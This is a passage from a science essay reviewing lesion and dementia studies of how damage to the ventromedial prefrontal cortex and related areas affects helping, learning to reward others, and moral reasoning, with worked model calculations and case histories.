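The patients look less selfish in other games. In *Investment and repayment in a trust game after ventromedial prefrontal damage* (2013), they invested more in a stranger than other people did. Healthy people invested less when a person decided whether they got anything back than when a computer did, presumably because it hurts to be cheated, but the patients invested about the same in both cases. The patients also returned less money than other people when they received an investment themselves, which suggests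 that the damage hadn't made them more generous. They seem to have been indifferent to betrayal, whether they risked being cheated or had the chance to cheat someone else.

Results from a public goods game are harder to explain away. Several players each decide how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally, so a selfish player keeps his own money and still gets a share of what the others put in. *Economic and social values in the brain* cites one study in which vmPFC patients were more likely than others to cooperate, while patients with damage higher up and further to the side were less likely to. This is a single result, but it conflicts with the idea that vmPFC damage makes people generally selfish.

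Studies using the ultimatum game have produced conflicting results. Early studies found that patients rejected unfair offers more often than other people, which Koenigs and colleagues attributed to poorly controlled frustration. A later study replicated this only when the money was an abstract sum to be collected later. When the cash was in front of them, patients accepted unfair offers as often as other people did. A more recent study found patients more willing than others to accept unfair offers. The experiment with cash suggests that patients may have trouble valuing rewards they can't see, a problem unrelated to fairness.

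A design flaw in all these games is that giving someone £3 costs the giver £3, so a patient who gives less may care less about the stranger or more about his own money.

### Squeezing a handle for a stranger

Lockwood and colleagues avoided this problem by having people exert physical effort. Each participant first squeezed a handle as hard as possible, so the researchers could adjust the task to their strength. Participants then made 150 choices between resting for one credit and squeezing at 30 to 70 per cent of their maximum for two to ten credits. The credits became money for the participant in half of the choices and for someone else in the other half, and the two halves were otherwise the same.

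The participants knew almost nothing about the other person. They saw a gloved hand wave from the other side of a door, and neither person spoke. The researchers told them that this person would not know about the task, so the participants had no reason to expect thanks or repayment. The hand belonged to a colleague of the researchers, but no participant reported doubting that their choices affected a real person.

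The 25 patients with vmPFC damage, the 15 lesion controls and the 40 healthy people were similar in age, apathy and attention. The patients' lesions were small, averaging about three cubic centimetres, and all were at least two years old. The healthy people had more education, but correcting for this did not change the results.

The vmPFC patients earned as much for themselves as the lesion controls did and about 5 per cent less than the healthy people did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they earned 24 per cent less for the stranger than the lesion controls did and 27 per cent less than the healthy people did. Their odds of choosing to work for the stranger were about a quarter of the lesion controls' and a third of the healthy people's.

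A study can miss a real difference between groups, so Lockwood and colleagues also tested how strongly their data supported there being no difference. For credits that participants earned for themselves, the data were about three times as likely if the vmPFC patients and lesion controls did not differ as if they did. By convention, a ratio of three is the threshold for substantial evidence. The patients' normal motivation to work for themselves is therefore reasonably well supported, but not certain.

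### What the effort costs

Lockwood and colleagues then fitted a model of effort discounting, the loss of a reward's value as the effort needed to get it rises. They compared 12 versions, and the best for all three groups was:

value of working = R − K × E²

R is the number of credits and E is the effort level, which runs from 2 for the lightest squeeze to 6 for the hardest. Squaring E makes hard squeezes disproportionately costly. K is how much a particular person minds effort, and each person has one K for earning money for themselves and another for earning it for the stranger. Resting is always worth 1. The results that Lockwood and colleagues give in their supplement imply these typical values of K:

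| Group | K for self | K for the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| vmPFC damage | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Damage elsewhere | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| No damage | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Suppose the offer is four credits for a squeeze at level 5, which is 60 per cent of maximum strength. With a K of 0.04, working is worth 4 − 0.04 × 25 = 3, compared with 1 for resting. With a K of 0.15, working is worth 4 − 0.15 × 25 = 0.25, so resting is better. A typical vmPFC patient should therefore accept this offer for himself but refuse it for the stranger, while a typical person in either of the other groups should accept it for both.

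People do not always pick the better option, so the model converts the difference in value into a probability:

probability of working = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (value − 1)))

β measures how consistently someone's choices follow the values. If β is 1, the patient accepts the offer about 88 per cent of the time for himself and 32 per cent of the time for the stranger. The vmPFC patients were about as consistent as other people, so random choosing does not explain why they helped less.

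Everyone minded effort more when a stranger got the money. Compared with damage elsewhere in the brain, ventromedial prefrontal damage roughly doubled K, the measure of how steeply effort lowers a reward's value, when the money went to a stranger. It did not change K when participants earned the money for themselves.

Some patients also agreed to work for the stranger and then did not squeeze hard enough, which Lockwood and colleagues call "superficial prosociality". When the vmPFC patients chose to work for themselves, they reached the required force 95 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the stranger. Healthy people managed 98 and 97 per cent. Weak hands can't explain the patients' gap, because they used the same hands for both. But the lesion controls showed a gap about half as large, and the two patient groups did not differ reliably. Lockwood and colleagues write in their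 abstract that the vmPFC patients exerted less force for others than both control groups did, but their supplement supports this only for the comparison with healthy people. The evidence that patients choose to help less is stronger than the evidence that they try less hard once they have chosen to help.

The damage also affected how patients responded to effort when only their own money was at stake. Healthy people accepted 92 per cent of the easiest offers and 64 per cent of the hardest. The vmPFC patients accepted 81 per cent and 63 per cent, so difficulty mattered less to them. This was true whether the money went to them or to someone else. Something had changed in how they weighed effort in general, even though they earned a normal amount for themselves.

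### Where in the vmPFC?

Lockwood and colleagues mapped the lesions of 45 patients, including five with damage near the vmPFC whom they had left out of the group comparisons. Damage on the inner surface of the vmPFC, in area 14 and the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex (sgACC), was associated with less willingness to help. Patients with damage there worked less for the stranger and more for themselves than patients without it.

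Among the 25 patients with vmPFC damage, the researchers found the opposite pattern further to the side, in area 13. Patients with damage there were more willing than the others to work for the stranger, and somewhat less willing to work for themselves. In the first version of the paper, the researchers described this as a paradoxical increase in prosocial motivation.

One of the journal's reviewers objected that every patient in that analysis had vmPFC damage, so the patients with damage at the side might simply have been closer to normal than those with damage in a worse place. Lockwood and colleagues accepted that their wording was unclear, removed "paradoxically" and wrote that these patients were "relatively" more prosocial. They also pointed out that some vmPFC patients scored above the healthy average. But some people in any group would do so, and the map does not show that damage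 to area 13 makes anyone kinder than before.

Another map showed where damage made people respond less to larger rewards, whoever received them. This area included parts of areas 13 and 14 and the sgACC, so it overlapped with both regions linked to helping. The overlap counts against the idea that the inner surface of the vmPFC contains a circuit that deals only with other people, because damage to such a circuit should not affect how people respond to reward in general. However, neighbouring groups of neurons could still have separate functions, since lesions this large would damage both.

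### Learning what pays a stranger

Participants in the squeezing task could see how much effort each option required and how large the reward was. In ordinary life, people have to learn what helps others, often by trial and error. Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, tested this kind of learning in 28 patients with vmPFC damage, 21 lesion controls and 124 healthy people.

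On each trial, the participant chose between two unfamiliar symbols. One gave 100 points three times out of four and the other gave them one time out of four, and the participant had to learn which was which. In some blocks the points became money for the participant, and in others they became money for a stranger, whom the researchers introduced with the same gloved wave. In the remaining blocks the points appeared on the screen but nobody got any money, so the researchers could measure how well people learned when no reward was at stake. There were 48 trials for each recipient.

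When they played for the stranger, the vmPFC patients picked the better symbol 57 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They did significantly better when nobody benefited. Neither comparison group showed this drop.

The damage also affected how well patients chose for themselves. Healthy people and lesion controls chose more accurately when playing for themselves, with real money at stake, than when playing for no one. The vmPFC patients were no more accurate for themselves than for no one. Gueguen and colleagues suggest that the damage may have removed a general preference for real rewards over imaginary ones.

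### Good surprises and bad surprises

Gueguen and colleagues modelled the choices with the standard rule for learning from reward, in which the learning rate sets how far each prediction error moves the old value. Their version gives each person six learning rates, one for good surprises (outcomes better than expected) and one for bad surprises with each of the three recipients. Suppose a symbol starts with a value of 0.5, pays out on the first trial (an outcome of 1) and pays nothing on the second (an outcome of 0). For a vmPFC patient playing for the stranger, typical learning rates are 0.51 for good surprises and 0.22 for bad ones:

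after the win: 0.5 + 0.51 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.76

after the miss: 0.76 + 0.22 × (0 − 0.76) = 0.59

The same calculation for the other recipients and for healthy people, using the learning rates implied by the supplement of Gueguen and Cutler (2025), gives:

| Who is playing, and for whom | Rate for good surprises | Rate for bad surprises | Value after the win | Value after the miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
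| vmPFC patient, for self | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| vmPFC patient, for the stranger | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| vmPFC patient, for no one | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Healthy person, for self | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Healthy person, for the stranger | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Healthy person, for no one | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.61 |

After the same win and miss, the patient values the symbol much less when he is playing for the stranger. He learns less from the win than he would when playing for no one, and more from the miss than he would when playing for himself. Both differences were abnormal compared with both control groups, and they are the main evidence that the damage disrupts learning to reward others.

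The table also gives a reason for caution. When the stranger benefits, the patient and the healthy person have almost the same value. The patient's learning rate for good surprises is higher than the healthy person's with every recipient, and the difference is largest when nobody benefits. So the abnormal gap between "stranger" and "no one" arises largely because the patients reacted so strongly to points that were worth nothing. A higher rate is not better in this task, because the odds never changed and someone who reacts strongly to every win will be misled whenever the worse symbol happens to win. Gueguen and Cutler fitted the model to each group separately, so comparisons of absolute rates between groups are less reliable than comparisons between recipients within a group.

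The accuracy scores also need to be interpreted cautiously. The vmPFC patients were less accurate than healthy people both when playing for themselves and when playing for the stranger, and their drop in accuracy from self to stranger was no larger than in either comparison group. The damage impaired learning for the stranger more than learning for no one, but the accuracy scores don't show that it impaired learning for the stranger more than learning for oneself.

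Oddly, the patients also did worse when earning points for the stranger than when earning them for no one. If they had merely stopped caring about the stranger, they should have learned equally well in both cases. Perhaps they resented working for someone else, or perhaps thinking about another person interfered with their learning. The task can't distinguish between these explanations.

Damage to the sgACC was associated with weaker learning from better-than-expected outcomes for the stranger than for oneself or for no one. The damaged area overlapped with one that, in brain scans of healthy people, was active after prediction errors about rewards for others but not for oneself. This overlap is the best anatomical evidence in either study because the scans involved different people and a different method.

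Gueguen and colleagues also link learning from bad surprises to the anterior cingulate gyrus, a strip of cortex above the large bundle of fibres joining the brain's two halves. Bad surprises had more effect on patients with damage there when the patients played for the stranger than when they played for themselves. But the supplement shows that only one voxel in this region and its mirror image passed the statistical threshold, and only barely. Studies of monkeys are better evidence that the region matters. In one that Gueguen and colleagues cite, monkeys with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex could not learn to reward another monkey rather than no one.

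The two tasks give conflicting results for area 13. Patients with damage there were relatively willing to help in the squeezing task, but in the learning task, patients with such damage learned less from good surprises for the stranger than from good surprises for themselves. Willingness to help and learning how to help could depend on area 13 in different ways, but the conflict is another reason not to conclude that losing this region makes people kinder.

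### Probably the same patients

Most of the patients almost certainly took part in both studies, although the researchers do not say in either paper whether the groups overlapped. Both groups came from a database of 453 neurological patients, under the same ethics approval number. In both studies, the vmPFC patients were aged 37 to 76 and the lesion controls 28 to 74. Both sessions also included three other tasks, to be reported elsewhere.

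The learning study therefore does not independently replicate the squeezing study. If a few of the 25 patients in the squeezing study had never been generous, they probably affected both sets of results. Both maps point to the sgACC, but this agreement is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because the maps are drawn largely from the same lesions.

These patients may also differ from those in older studies. In the learning study, the vmPFC patients reported being as empathic as the other participants reported being. Koenigs and colleagues studied people with damage on both sides of the brain and severe problems in daily life, and relied partly on their families' descriptions. The newer patients may be less impaired, or they may not realise how much they have changed.

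### Is it a social loss?

The studies rule out several simple explanations of why adults with vmPFC damage do less for others. The patients still know moral rules. They work for themselves, so they are not too weak or apathetic to work. Patients with lesions elsewhere in the brain chose to help the stranger about as often as healthy people did, so brain damage in general does not explain the difference.

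The squeezing study also counts against a strict version of the common-currency view, on which the vmPFC values every reward in the same way. If that were right, damage to the vmPFC should also have reduced the value of the patients' own money. But no group of patients in the study showed the reverse pattern, losing the motivation to work for themselves while keeping the motivation to work for others. The stranger's money was the weaker motive in all three groups, so it might have been easier to disrupt. However, patients with damage on the inner surface worked more for themselves than other patients did, and a general weakening of motivation should have made them work less, if it had any effect.

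A better non-social explanation is that the patients have trouble with rewards they can't see. In the ultimatum game, putting cash on the table was enough to make their choices normal. Schneider and Koenigs list thinking about the future and about what might have been among the abilities that vmPFC damage impairs. In the learning study, the stranger was to receive his money in a sealed envelope after the participant had left, so participants could only imagine him receiving it. If this is the problem, patients should help more when they can watch the other person receive the money. But trouble with unseen rewards would not explain why they learned better when there was no reward for anyone.

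Even if the loss is specific to other people, it could be the loss of something learned, as when a stroke destroys the ability to read. Someone who has spent 50 years learning what pleases other people might well have come to use particular patches of cortex for it. The best anatomical evidence concerns learning from prediction errors in the sgACC, and a learning account would lead us to expect such a region.

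The drive account does not predict anything different here. Byrnes counts the vmPFC, like the rest of the cortex, as part of the learning subsystem. The innate detectors he proposes respond to seeing or hearing someone, but participants in these experiments knew the stranger only as a glove and a name on a screen, so any concern for him had to come from what they had learned about people. On Byrnes's account, damage to the cortex could stop the thought of a stranger from activating the drive for compassion.

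The results do rule out a simpler drive account, in which innate drives can produce help for a stranger without the vmPFC. The patients' lesions were centred on the cortex, so their drives were probably intact, yet they helped less. It isn't certain that the drives were intact, because some lesions in the learning study extended into the striatum. The vmPFC also sends signals down to the brainstem, so a lesion may cut a drive off from the rest of the brain without damaging it.

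Byrnes's account makes the riskier prediction that innate reactions to someone in visible distress survive the damage. The evidence is thin and slightly unfavourable. The six patients studied by Koenigs and colleagues hardly reacted to pictures of mutilated bodies. *Economic and social values in the brain* cites studies in which patients could recognise expressions but were less inclined to approach happy faces and to avoid unhappy ones, and another in which patients gave less money even to people who were suffering. But a picture is a poor substitute for someone screaming in the same room, and sweating in response to a picture may depend on the cortex interpreting it. None of these experiments shows how the patients would react to someone in pain in front of them.

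The learning account predicts that concern for others should fall along with other learned values. The damage does impair some of these. Patients often keep choosing an option after it stops being rewarded, and they keep choosing a food after they have eaten enough of it. Their preferences between foods or pictures also vary more from one occasion to the next, though the effect is small. Their enjoyment of rewards seems largely normal, and in one gambling task their bodies reacted normally to winning money. This pattern fits damage to a system that learns and updates values better than damage to the sources of pleasure. But Byrnes would expect this pattern too, since he thinks the vmPFC learns values from rewards that the hypothalamus and brainstem supply.

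## Does it matter whether the damage comes in childhood?

If the vmPFC helps people learn values, damage to it should do the most harm to someone who has not yet learned any. Comparing early damage with late damage can therefore help show whether the region only helps people act on their values or also helps them learn those values.

Suppose a small boy grabs another child's toy and something unpleasant follows, such as tears or a telling-off. With invented numbers, grabbing starts with a value of 0, the unpleasant outcome counts as −1 and the learning rate is 0.1. Under the standard learning rule, 30 such episodes lower the value of grabbing to about −0.96. If early brain damage cuts the learning rate to 0.01, they lower it only to about −0.26. Damage at age 40 doesn't have this effect if the rest of his brain has already stored the lesson. But if the vmPFC only turned stored values into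 action, early and late damage should leave people equally likely to grab.

Early brain damage usually does less harm than late damage. *The Comportmental Learning Disabilities of Early Frontal Lobe Damage* (Price, Daffner and colleagues, 1990) cites a large group of patients who had severe damage to the left side of the brain before age five. Most of them developed normal language. The same damage in an adult would probably cause severe and permanent language problems. So it would be surprising if early damage harmed caring more than late damage does.

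### Four childhood injuries

G.K., one of the two patients Price and colleagues describe, had bleeding around the brain in his first week of life, and scans later showed damage to both frontal lobes. By age eight he had serious behavioural problems. As an adult he had 27 psychiatric admissions and eight spells in prison within ten years, on charges that included assault and forgery. Once, after a ward attendant restricted him for bad behaviour, he escaped from the locked unit, scratched the attendant's car with broken glass and signed his own name. He then went back inside and denied what he had done.

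The other patient, M.H., developed normally until a car hit her when she was four. Within a year she began having violent outbursts, and her family grew terrified of her. She later had a baby, whom she dressed too lightly for bad weather, fed erratically and left alone for long periods. When social workers put the baby in foster care, M.H. was furious and saw nothing wrong with what she had done.

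In 1999 a team at the University of Iowa described two more people with early damage. One was a 20-year-old woman who had been run over by a vehicle at 15 months. She seemed to recover within days, but from the age of three she hardly responded to punishment. Later she stole, lied and attacked people, and she was dangerously insensitive to her baby's needs. The other was a 23-year-old man who had lost part of his right frontal lobe in tumour surgery at three months. He gave less trouble as a child, but as an adult he ran up large debts, stole, threatened people and did nothing for the child he had fathered. Neither showed any guilt. The team had also studied more than 25 people whose damage came in adulthood. They generally did not steal or attack anyone and, like EVR, mostly harmed themselves.

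Upbringing does not obviously explain the difference. Both Iowa patients grew up in stable homes with college-educated parents, and their siblings behaved normally. None of M.H.'s five siblings had problems like hers. G.K.'s mother had depression and alcoholism, but four of his five brothers graduated from college.

### What they could say about right and wrong

Psychologists often measure moral reasoning on Lawrence Kohlberg's scale. An interviewer asks whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and scores the reasons rather than the answer. At the lowest of three levels, people think about punishment and their own interests. At the middle level they appeal to duty and others' expectations, and at the highest to general principles.

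Both Iowa patients reasoned at the lowest level, which most people outgrow by adolescence. So did M.H., who said that if Heinz stole the drug he would go to jail and "fry in the electric chair". People injured as adults do better on this kind of test. *Unravelling moral cognition in acquired brain injury* (Lloyd, Montoya and colleagues, 2021), a review of 27 studies, identifies seven who took one, all of whom reasoned at the middle or highest level.

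Lloyd and colleagues put G.K. at the lowest level too, but Price and colleagues had scored him at the middle one. He said that Heinz should steal the drug because human life is sacred and matters more than money. But after G.K. made a vulnerable woman pregnant, his main worry was that her father might kill him. Despite brain damage in his first week of life, he had learned to give a good moral reason, but it seems to have had little effect on what he did.

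The patients also had trouble with problems unrelated to morality. In one task, the Iowa patients chose cards from four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card but cost $1,250 in penalties for every ten cards, a net loss of $250. The other two paid $50 a card and cost $250 for every ten, a net gain of $250. Healthy people learn to prefer the second pair, but the patients kept choosing from the first.

Healthy people's palms also begin to sweat slightly before they choose from a bad deck. The patients' palms sweated normally at a sudden loud noise, but not before a bad choice. They had an innate reaction to something unpleasant, but experience had not taught them to react in advance. Adults with later damage show the same pattern, so the card game results alone do not explain the difference between the two groups. But a child who cannot learn such warnings still has far more to learn than an adult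 does.

### Selfish answers to easy questions

Four life stories are too few to establish that timing matters. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency* (2014) describes a larger comparison by Bradley Taber-Thomas, Erik Asp and other researchers. They gave 50 hypothetical scenarios to people whose vmPFC was damaged at age 16 or younger. *Egocentric, Thief and/or murderer* (Ulu, 2014) gives the group sizes: eight people with early vmPFC damage, nine with early damage elsewhere, six with adult vmPFC damage and 12 healthy people. Koenigs and colleagues had tested the last two groups in 2007.

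In the hard cases, such as smothering the baby, vmPFC patients again said yes more often than the comparison groups. The age at injury mattered in easy cases where the act would benefit only the person doing it, such as harming an annoying boss. People with early vmPFC damage approved of these acts significantly more often than any other group. Those injured before age five approved most often, followed by those injured between about eight and 17. Patients injured as adults rarely approved, much like healthy people.

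The groups did not differ significantly in other easy scenarios, where the act would help somebody else, such as lying to save people from physical harm. Early damage therefore did not make people approve of everything. The researchers conclude that people with early damage appreciate other people's welfare but have trouble weighing it against their own interests. That conclusion may be too generous, since approving of a helpful lie requires no sacrifice. People with early damage may only have learned, as G.K. had, that saving people counts as a good reason.

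The groups also differed in age. Lloyd and colleagues report that the people with early vmPFC damage were 17 to 37 years old at testing, while those with adult damage were 43 to 66. Younger people might approve of selfish acts more readily even without vmPFC damage, though this explanation is less likely if the people with early damage elsewhere in the brain were also young.

Taber-Thomas and his colleagues also reanalysed answers from criminals with psychopathy, a disorder whose signs include callousness and lack of remorse. These criminals approved of self-serving acts more often than other criminals did. Daniel Tranel, the study's senior author, says psychopaths' brains look entirely normal on ordinary scans. But the vmPFC may still work differently in them. Finger and her colleagues scanned children during a task in which a previously correct choice starts to bring punishment. The vmPFC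 responded abnormally to punished errors in children with psychopathic traits, compared with healthy children and children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

### Abnormal from birth

*Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (Boes, Grafft and colleagues, 2011) describes B.W., a 14-year-old boy whose left vmPFC had formed abnormally before birth. Unlike children injured as toddlers, he had never had time to learn with a working vmPFC. His parents noticed nothing unusual until he had seizures at four, and his bad behaviour began at six. He stole, lied and persuaded friends to take money from their parents. One night his father restrained him because he feared B.W. would hurt a sibling, and the next day B.W. crept up behind his father and hit him on the head with a wrench. His parents filled in a questionnaire about callousness, on which he scored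 9 and the three siblings they rated scored 1 each.

Boes and colleagues compare him with two adults who had damage of similar size in the same place but had mild problems in daily life or none. But B.W. also had other medical problems. Tissue that surgeons removed to treat his epilepsy contained abnormal cells from his left amygdala. His seizures had become more frequent as his behaviour got worse, and he had taken several drugs that act on the brain. Boes and colleagues reply that epilepsy patients very often have abnormal tissue in and around the amygdala and hardly ever behave like B.W., so the amygdala is unlikely to be the sole cause. They accept that the combination may have mattered.

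Like G.K., B.W. knew more about morality than his behaviour suggested. When he discussed moral dilemmas, he thought mainly about avoiding trouble for himself. But he rated moral offences as worse than breaches of convention, as his siblings did, and he said the reason not to punch someone is that it causes pain.

### How far can so few cases be trusted?

Price and colleagues saw their patients because the patients behaved badly. A child with the same damage who grew up kind would have had no reason to see them. In *Consistency of neuropsychological outcome following damage to prefrontal cortex* (2009), Anderson, Wisnowski and colleagues reduced this problem by studying all seven suitable patients in the Iowa registry, whose frontal damage had occurred before birth or by about the age of five. Six of the seven had severe social problems. Among seven people with childhood damage elsewhere in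 the brain, three had mild social problems and none had severe ones.

The psychologist who rated the patients knew the purpose of the study, which could have biased the scores. The adults' circumstances are harder to attribute to bias. None of the three adults with frontal damage could live independently, whereas both adults in the comparison group had degrees, jobs and spouses.

The seventh patient, a girl of nine, got on well at school even though she had lost at least three quarters of the right vmPFC. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the right side may matter less in girls than in boys. She may also develop problems later, since many of these children seem to do so as they get older. Two of the six impaired patients had no recorded damage to the vmPFC or the sgACC, only to other frontal areas or the nerve fibres underneath. The registry therefore better supports a claim about early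 damage to the front of the brain than one about the vmPFC in particular.

Many of the patients with early damage had injuries on both sides of the brain, which may partly explain why they did so badly. All four registry patients with damage on both sides had severe problems, compared with two of the three with damage on the right only. But the extent of the damage alone does not explain the 1999 results, because that team chose six patients injured as adults whose damage covered all the areas injured in the two early cases and more. Car accidents can also cause brain injuries that scans don't show, which may have happened to M.H. and the Iowa woman, but not to the Iowa man or B.W.

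The Iowa studies are not fully independent of one another. Two of the seven registry patients appear to be the pair from 1999, the 2014 group came from the same registry, and B.W. was also an Iowa patient.

Other research mostly supports the pattern. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* cites two more studies in which earlier damage led to milder cognitive problems but worse social and moral reasoning. *Moral reasoning in children with focal brain insults to frontotemporal regions* tested 15 patients aged 8 to 16, and according to Lloyd and colleagues, those with earlier injuries reasoned less maturely. Because some of these injuries were in the temporal lobes, the study is weak evidence about the vmPFC alone.

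The results for adolescents are mixed. Lloyd and colleagues describe three studies that gave much the same task to adolescents with head injuries. In one, the injured adolescents reasoned as maturely as healthy ones. In another, only those with moderate or severe injuries did worse, and in the third the injured group did worse regardless of severity. *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* notes that most reported cases of frontal damage in childhood happened at age four or younger, so there is little evidence about when the risk begins to fall.

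Lloyd and colleagues also point out that studies of age at injury have mostly scored people's reasons, while studies of damage to particular regions have mostly scored their decisions, which makes the two almost impossible to compare. The 2014 study avoids this problem because every group answered the same kind of question. It is the best evidence that timing matters, but it included only eight people with early vmPFC damage.

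### What early damage prevents

The most likely explanation is that children need both information about how to behave and some emotional or reward signal that makes hurting others unpleasant or helping them pleasant. This signal seems to depend on healthy frontal cortex, probably including the vmPFC, for its full effect on learning.

Poor self-control doesn't seem to fully explain these effects. All six impaired patients in the registry were highly impulsive, but B.W. planned the attack on his father, and the people in the 2014 study approved of selfish acts when there was no temptation to resist. Boes and colleagues suggest that distant brain regions may need a working vmPFC to develop normally. Early damage would then be worse partly because its effects spread through the brain. Existing studies can't distinguish this from a failure of learning, and both may happen.

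Exposure to moral norms is not enough to make a child moral if a learning signal is missing. These patients heard much the same rules as their siblings, and some could repeat them. Anderson and colleagues retell Ackerly and Benton's 1948 account of J.P., who had little or no right frontal lobe. He learned to be exceptionally polite to adults, but other children heartily disliked him and he repeatedly stole cars. He learned very little from punishment. As a toddler, he kept wandering more than a mile from home, however severely his father whipped him.

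To develop morally, children probably need both the experience of living with other people and a brain that can learn from it. *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents* cites evidence that adolescents who have suffered social deprivation also have problems with moral development.

This is compatible with the drive, mixed and learning accounts, because none of them relies on exposure alone. In the example of the boy and the toy, the −1 could come from innate compassion for the other child on the drive account. On the mixed account, it could come from something cruder, such as an innate dislike of the sound of crying. On the learning account, it could come from a telling-off or from losing a playmate. The calculation is the same in all three cases, so damage that stops the −1 from changing the value of grabbing would have the same effect.

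The accounts do differ on how much concern should develop despite the damage. If innate social drives can train other parts of a young cortex, some concern should still develop. The Iowa patients showed little or none, which is slight evidence against that version of the drive account. The drive account in general could still be right if the drives had no other route into the cortex, or if the patients had more concern than their behaviour showed.

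The learning account predicts that the damage will impair other learned values as much as concern for people. The Iowa man did neglect his health and finances, but B.W. wanted a mobile phone and an electric scooter so badly that he apparently faked suicidal feelings to get them. The damage may impair values that people learn from later consequences, while sparing the appeal of things that bring quick pleasure. Concern for others could be one of the values learned from later consequences, whether or not an innate drive helps to start it.

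## What does frontotemporal dementia take away from people who used to care?

Children with early frontal damage may never have learned to care much about others, but most people who develop behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD) had decades to learn. *Assessing criminal responsibility and recidivism risk* gives an average age of onset of about 58 for this family of diseases, with a range of 35 to 80. By the time symptoms begin, a patient's family knows well how he used to treat people.

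Besides losing empathy, patients lose their inhibitions, become apathetic, repeat the same actions or rituals, and eat differently, often craving sweet food. Memory for recent events tends to be less impaired than planning and self-control. The decline takes years. Liljegren, Landqvist Waldö and colleagues reviewed the records of 119 Swedes with various forms of frontotemporal dementia and found that half had lived with it for eight years or more (*Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, 2019).

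*Enhanced Positive Emotional Reactivity Undermines Empathy in Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia* (Hua, Sible and colleagues, 2018) reports that bvFTD causes early tissue loss in the frontoinsula, where the front of the insula meets the frontal lobe, and in the anterior cingulate cortex. These are the hubs of a network that also includes the thalamus (a relay station in the middle of the brain), the amygdala, the lower part of the striatum, the hypothalamus and the brainstem, all of which the disease also damages. So bvFTD can affect both the cortex, which learns values, and the deep structures where Byrnes places the innate drives, whereas damage confined to the vmPFC leaves those deep structures mostly intact.

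Even after 40 years of practice, a value learned through a drive should fade once that drive stops producing reward, as the value of her brother's hugs did for the toddler. If disease stops a friend's relief from being rewarding, the same learning rate would remove most of the value of comforting her within twenty occasions. If the disease instead destroys the tissue that stores the value, the value would be lost without any such occasions. Caring should survive only if it depends on neither the reward nor the damaged tissue.

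### Giving that costs nothing

In *Prosocial deficits in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia relate to reward network atrophy*, Sturm, Perry and colleagues (2017) adapted a task from research on monkeys. In the original task, a monkey chooses between a token that gets it a slice of apple and a token that also gets a slice for its neighbour behind a transparent screen. Monkeys usually choose the token that feeds both.

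In the human version, the Giving Game, 20 people with bvFTD, 15 with Alzheimer's disease and 39 healthy people played for quarters. Each sat next to an experimenter and chose between two cards 36 times. On nine trials, the participant won the same amount with either card, but one gave the experimenter more. On another nine, giving the experimenter more meant winning less. The other 18 trials each had an obviously better card, to check that people understood the game.

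| How often participants chose | bvFTD | Alzheimer's disease | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| To give when it cost them nothing | 70% | 76% | 88% |
| To give when it cost them money | 25% | 31% | 20% |
| The card that paid them more, when the experimenter's pay was the same | 96% | 91% | 97% |

The people with bvFTD gave less than healthy people when giving was free: $2.71 against $3.05, out of a possible $3.75. They don't seem to have misunderstood the game, since 14 of the 15 patients asked believed the experimenter would really be paid, and they were more confident of this than healthy people were.

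Greed can't explain the result, because withholding the money gained the patients nothing. Indifference is more plausible, though someone who looked only at his own winnings would have no reason to prefer either card, so he would give about half the time. The patients gave 70 per cent of the time, so on average they kept some preference for giving. But a patient who forgot to look at the experimenter's winnings would choose the same way as one who looked and didn't care.

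Free giving also doesn't count as prosocial motivation in the strict sense, which requires a sacrifice. When giving did cost money, the three groups did not differ reliably, and the patients with bvFTD gave slightly more often than healthy people. But healthy people gave so seldom that the patients could hardly have given much less, so this isn't good evidence that the patients were still generous. The result still differs from that of the handle-squeezing study, where patients with vmPFC damage did less for a stranger specifically when helping took effort.

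The comparison with Alzheimer's disease is also inconclusive. Alzheimer's patients serve the same purpose as lesion controls, because their disease largely spares emotion networks. Their free giving fell between that of the other two groups and did not differ reliably from either, so the Giving Game doesn't show that the loss is specific to bvFTD.

Free giving also had practically no correlation with what relatives said about participants' concern for others. The only part of the empathy questionnaire that predicted free giving was how readily people identify with characters in books and films.

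Sturm and colleagues then compared giving with brain scans from 58 participants. People with a smaller right pulvinar, a part of the thalamus with strong connections to the insula and the anterior cingulate, gave less, although this link narrowly missed the usual threshold after correction for multiple tests. People with a smaller left ventral striatum, a central part of the brain's reward system, gave *more*, and that link met the threshold. The researchers suggest that damage on the left may weaken control of positive emotion, and they cite a patient who became excessively generous after a stroke deep in the left side of the brain. They may be right, but "reward network atrophy" is then a poor explanation of stinginess, since the clearer of the two links is between a smaller reward region and more giving.

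### Feeling for someone who gets hurt

Other researchers have measured the feelings that might motivate giving. In *Primary empathy deficits in frontotemporal dementia*, Baez, Manes and colleagues (2014) showed 25 short animated scenes to people with mild bvFTD and to 30 healthy people. In 11 scenes one person hurt another on purpose, for example by stepping on his toe. In another 11 the harm was accidental, and in three nobody got hurt. The faces were hidden, so participants had to judge from posture and movement. Of the 37 patients who joined the study, 33 could do the task.

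After each scene, participants judged whether the act was deliberate, how much harm the person meant to do, how sad they felt for the victim, how upset they felt themselves, how wrong the act was, and how much punishment it deserved. The patients were worse than healthy people at recognising accidents as accidents and saw more malice in them. They even rated harmless acts, such as giving someone a flower, as more wrong and more deserving of punishment than healthy people did.

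Most of these mistakes seem to come from problems with planning, self-control and working memory. When Baez and colleagues adjusted for the patients' scores on tests of these abilities, the only difference that remained was that patients felt less sad for the victims of deliberate harm. It also remained when they adjusted for how well patients recognised emotions and inferred other people's mental states. Patients with low scores on a general test of mental ability showed no less concern than patients with high scores. Baez and colleagues conclude that the loss of concern is a primary symptom, meaning that it does not result from another deficit.

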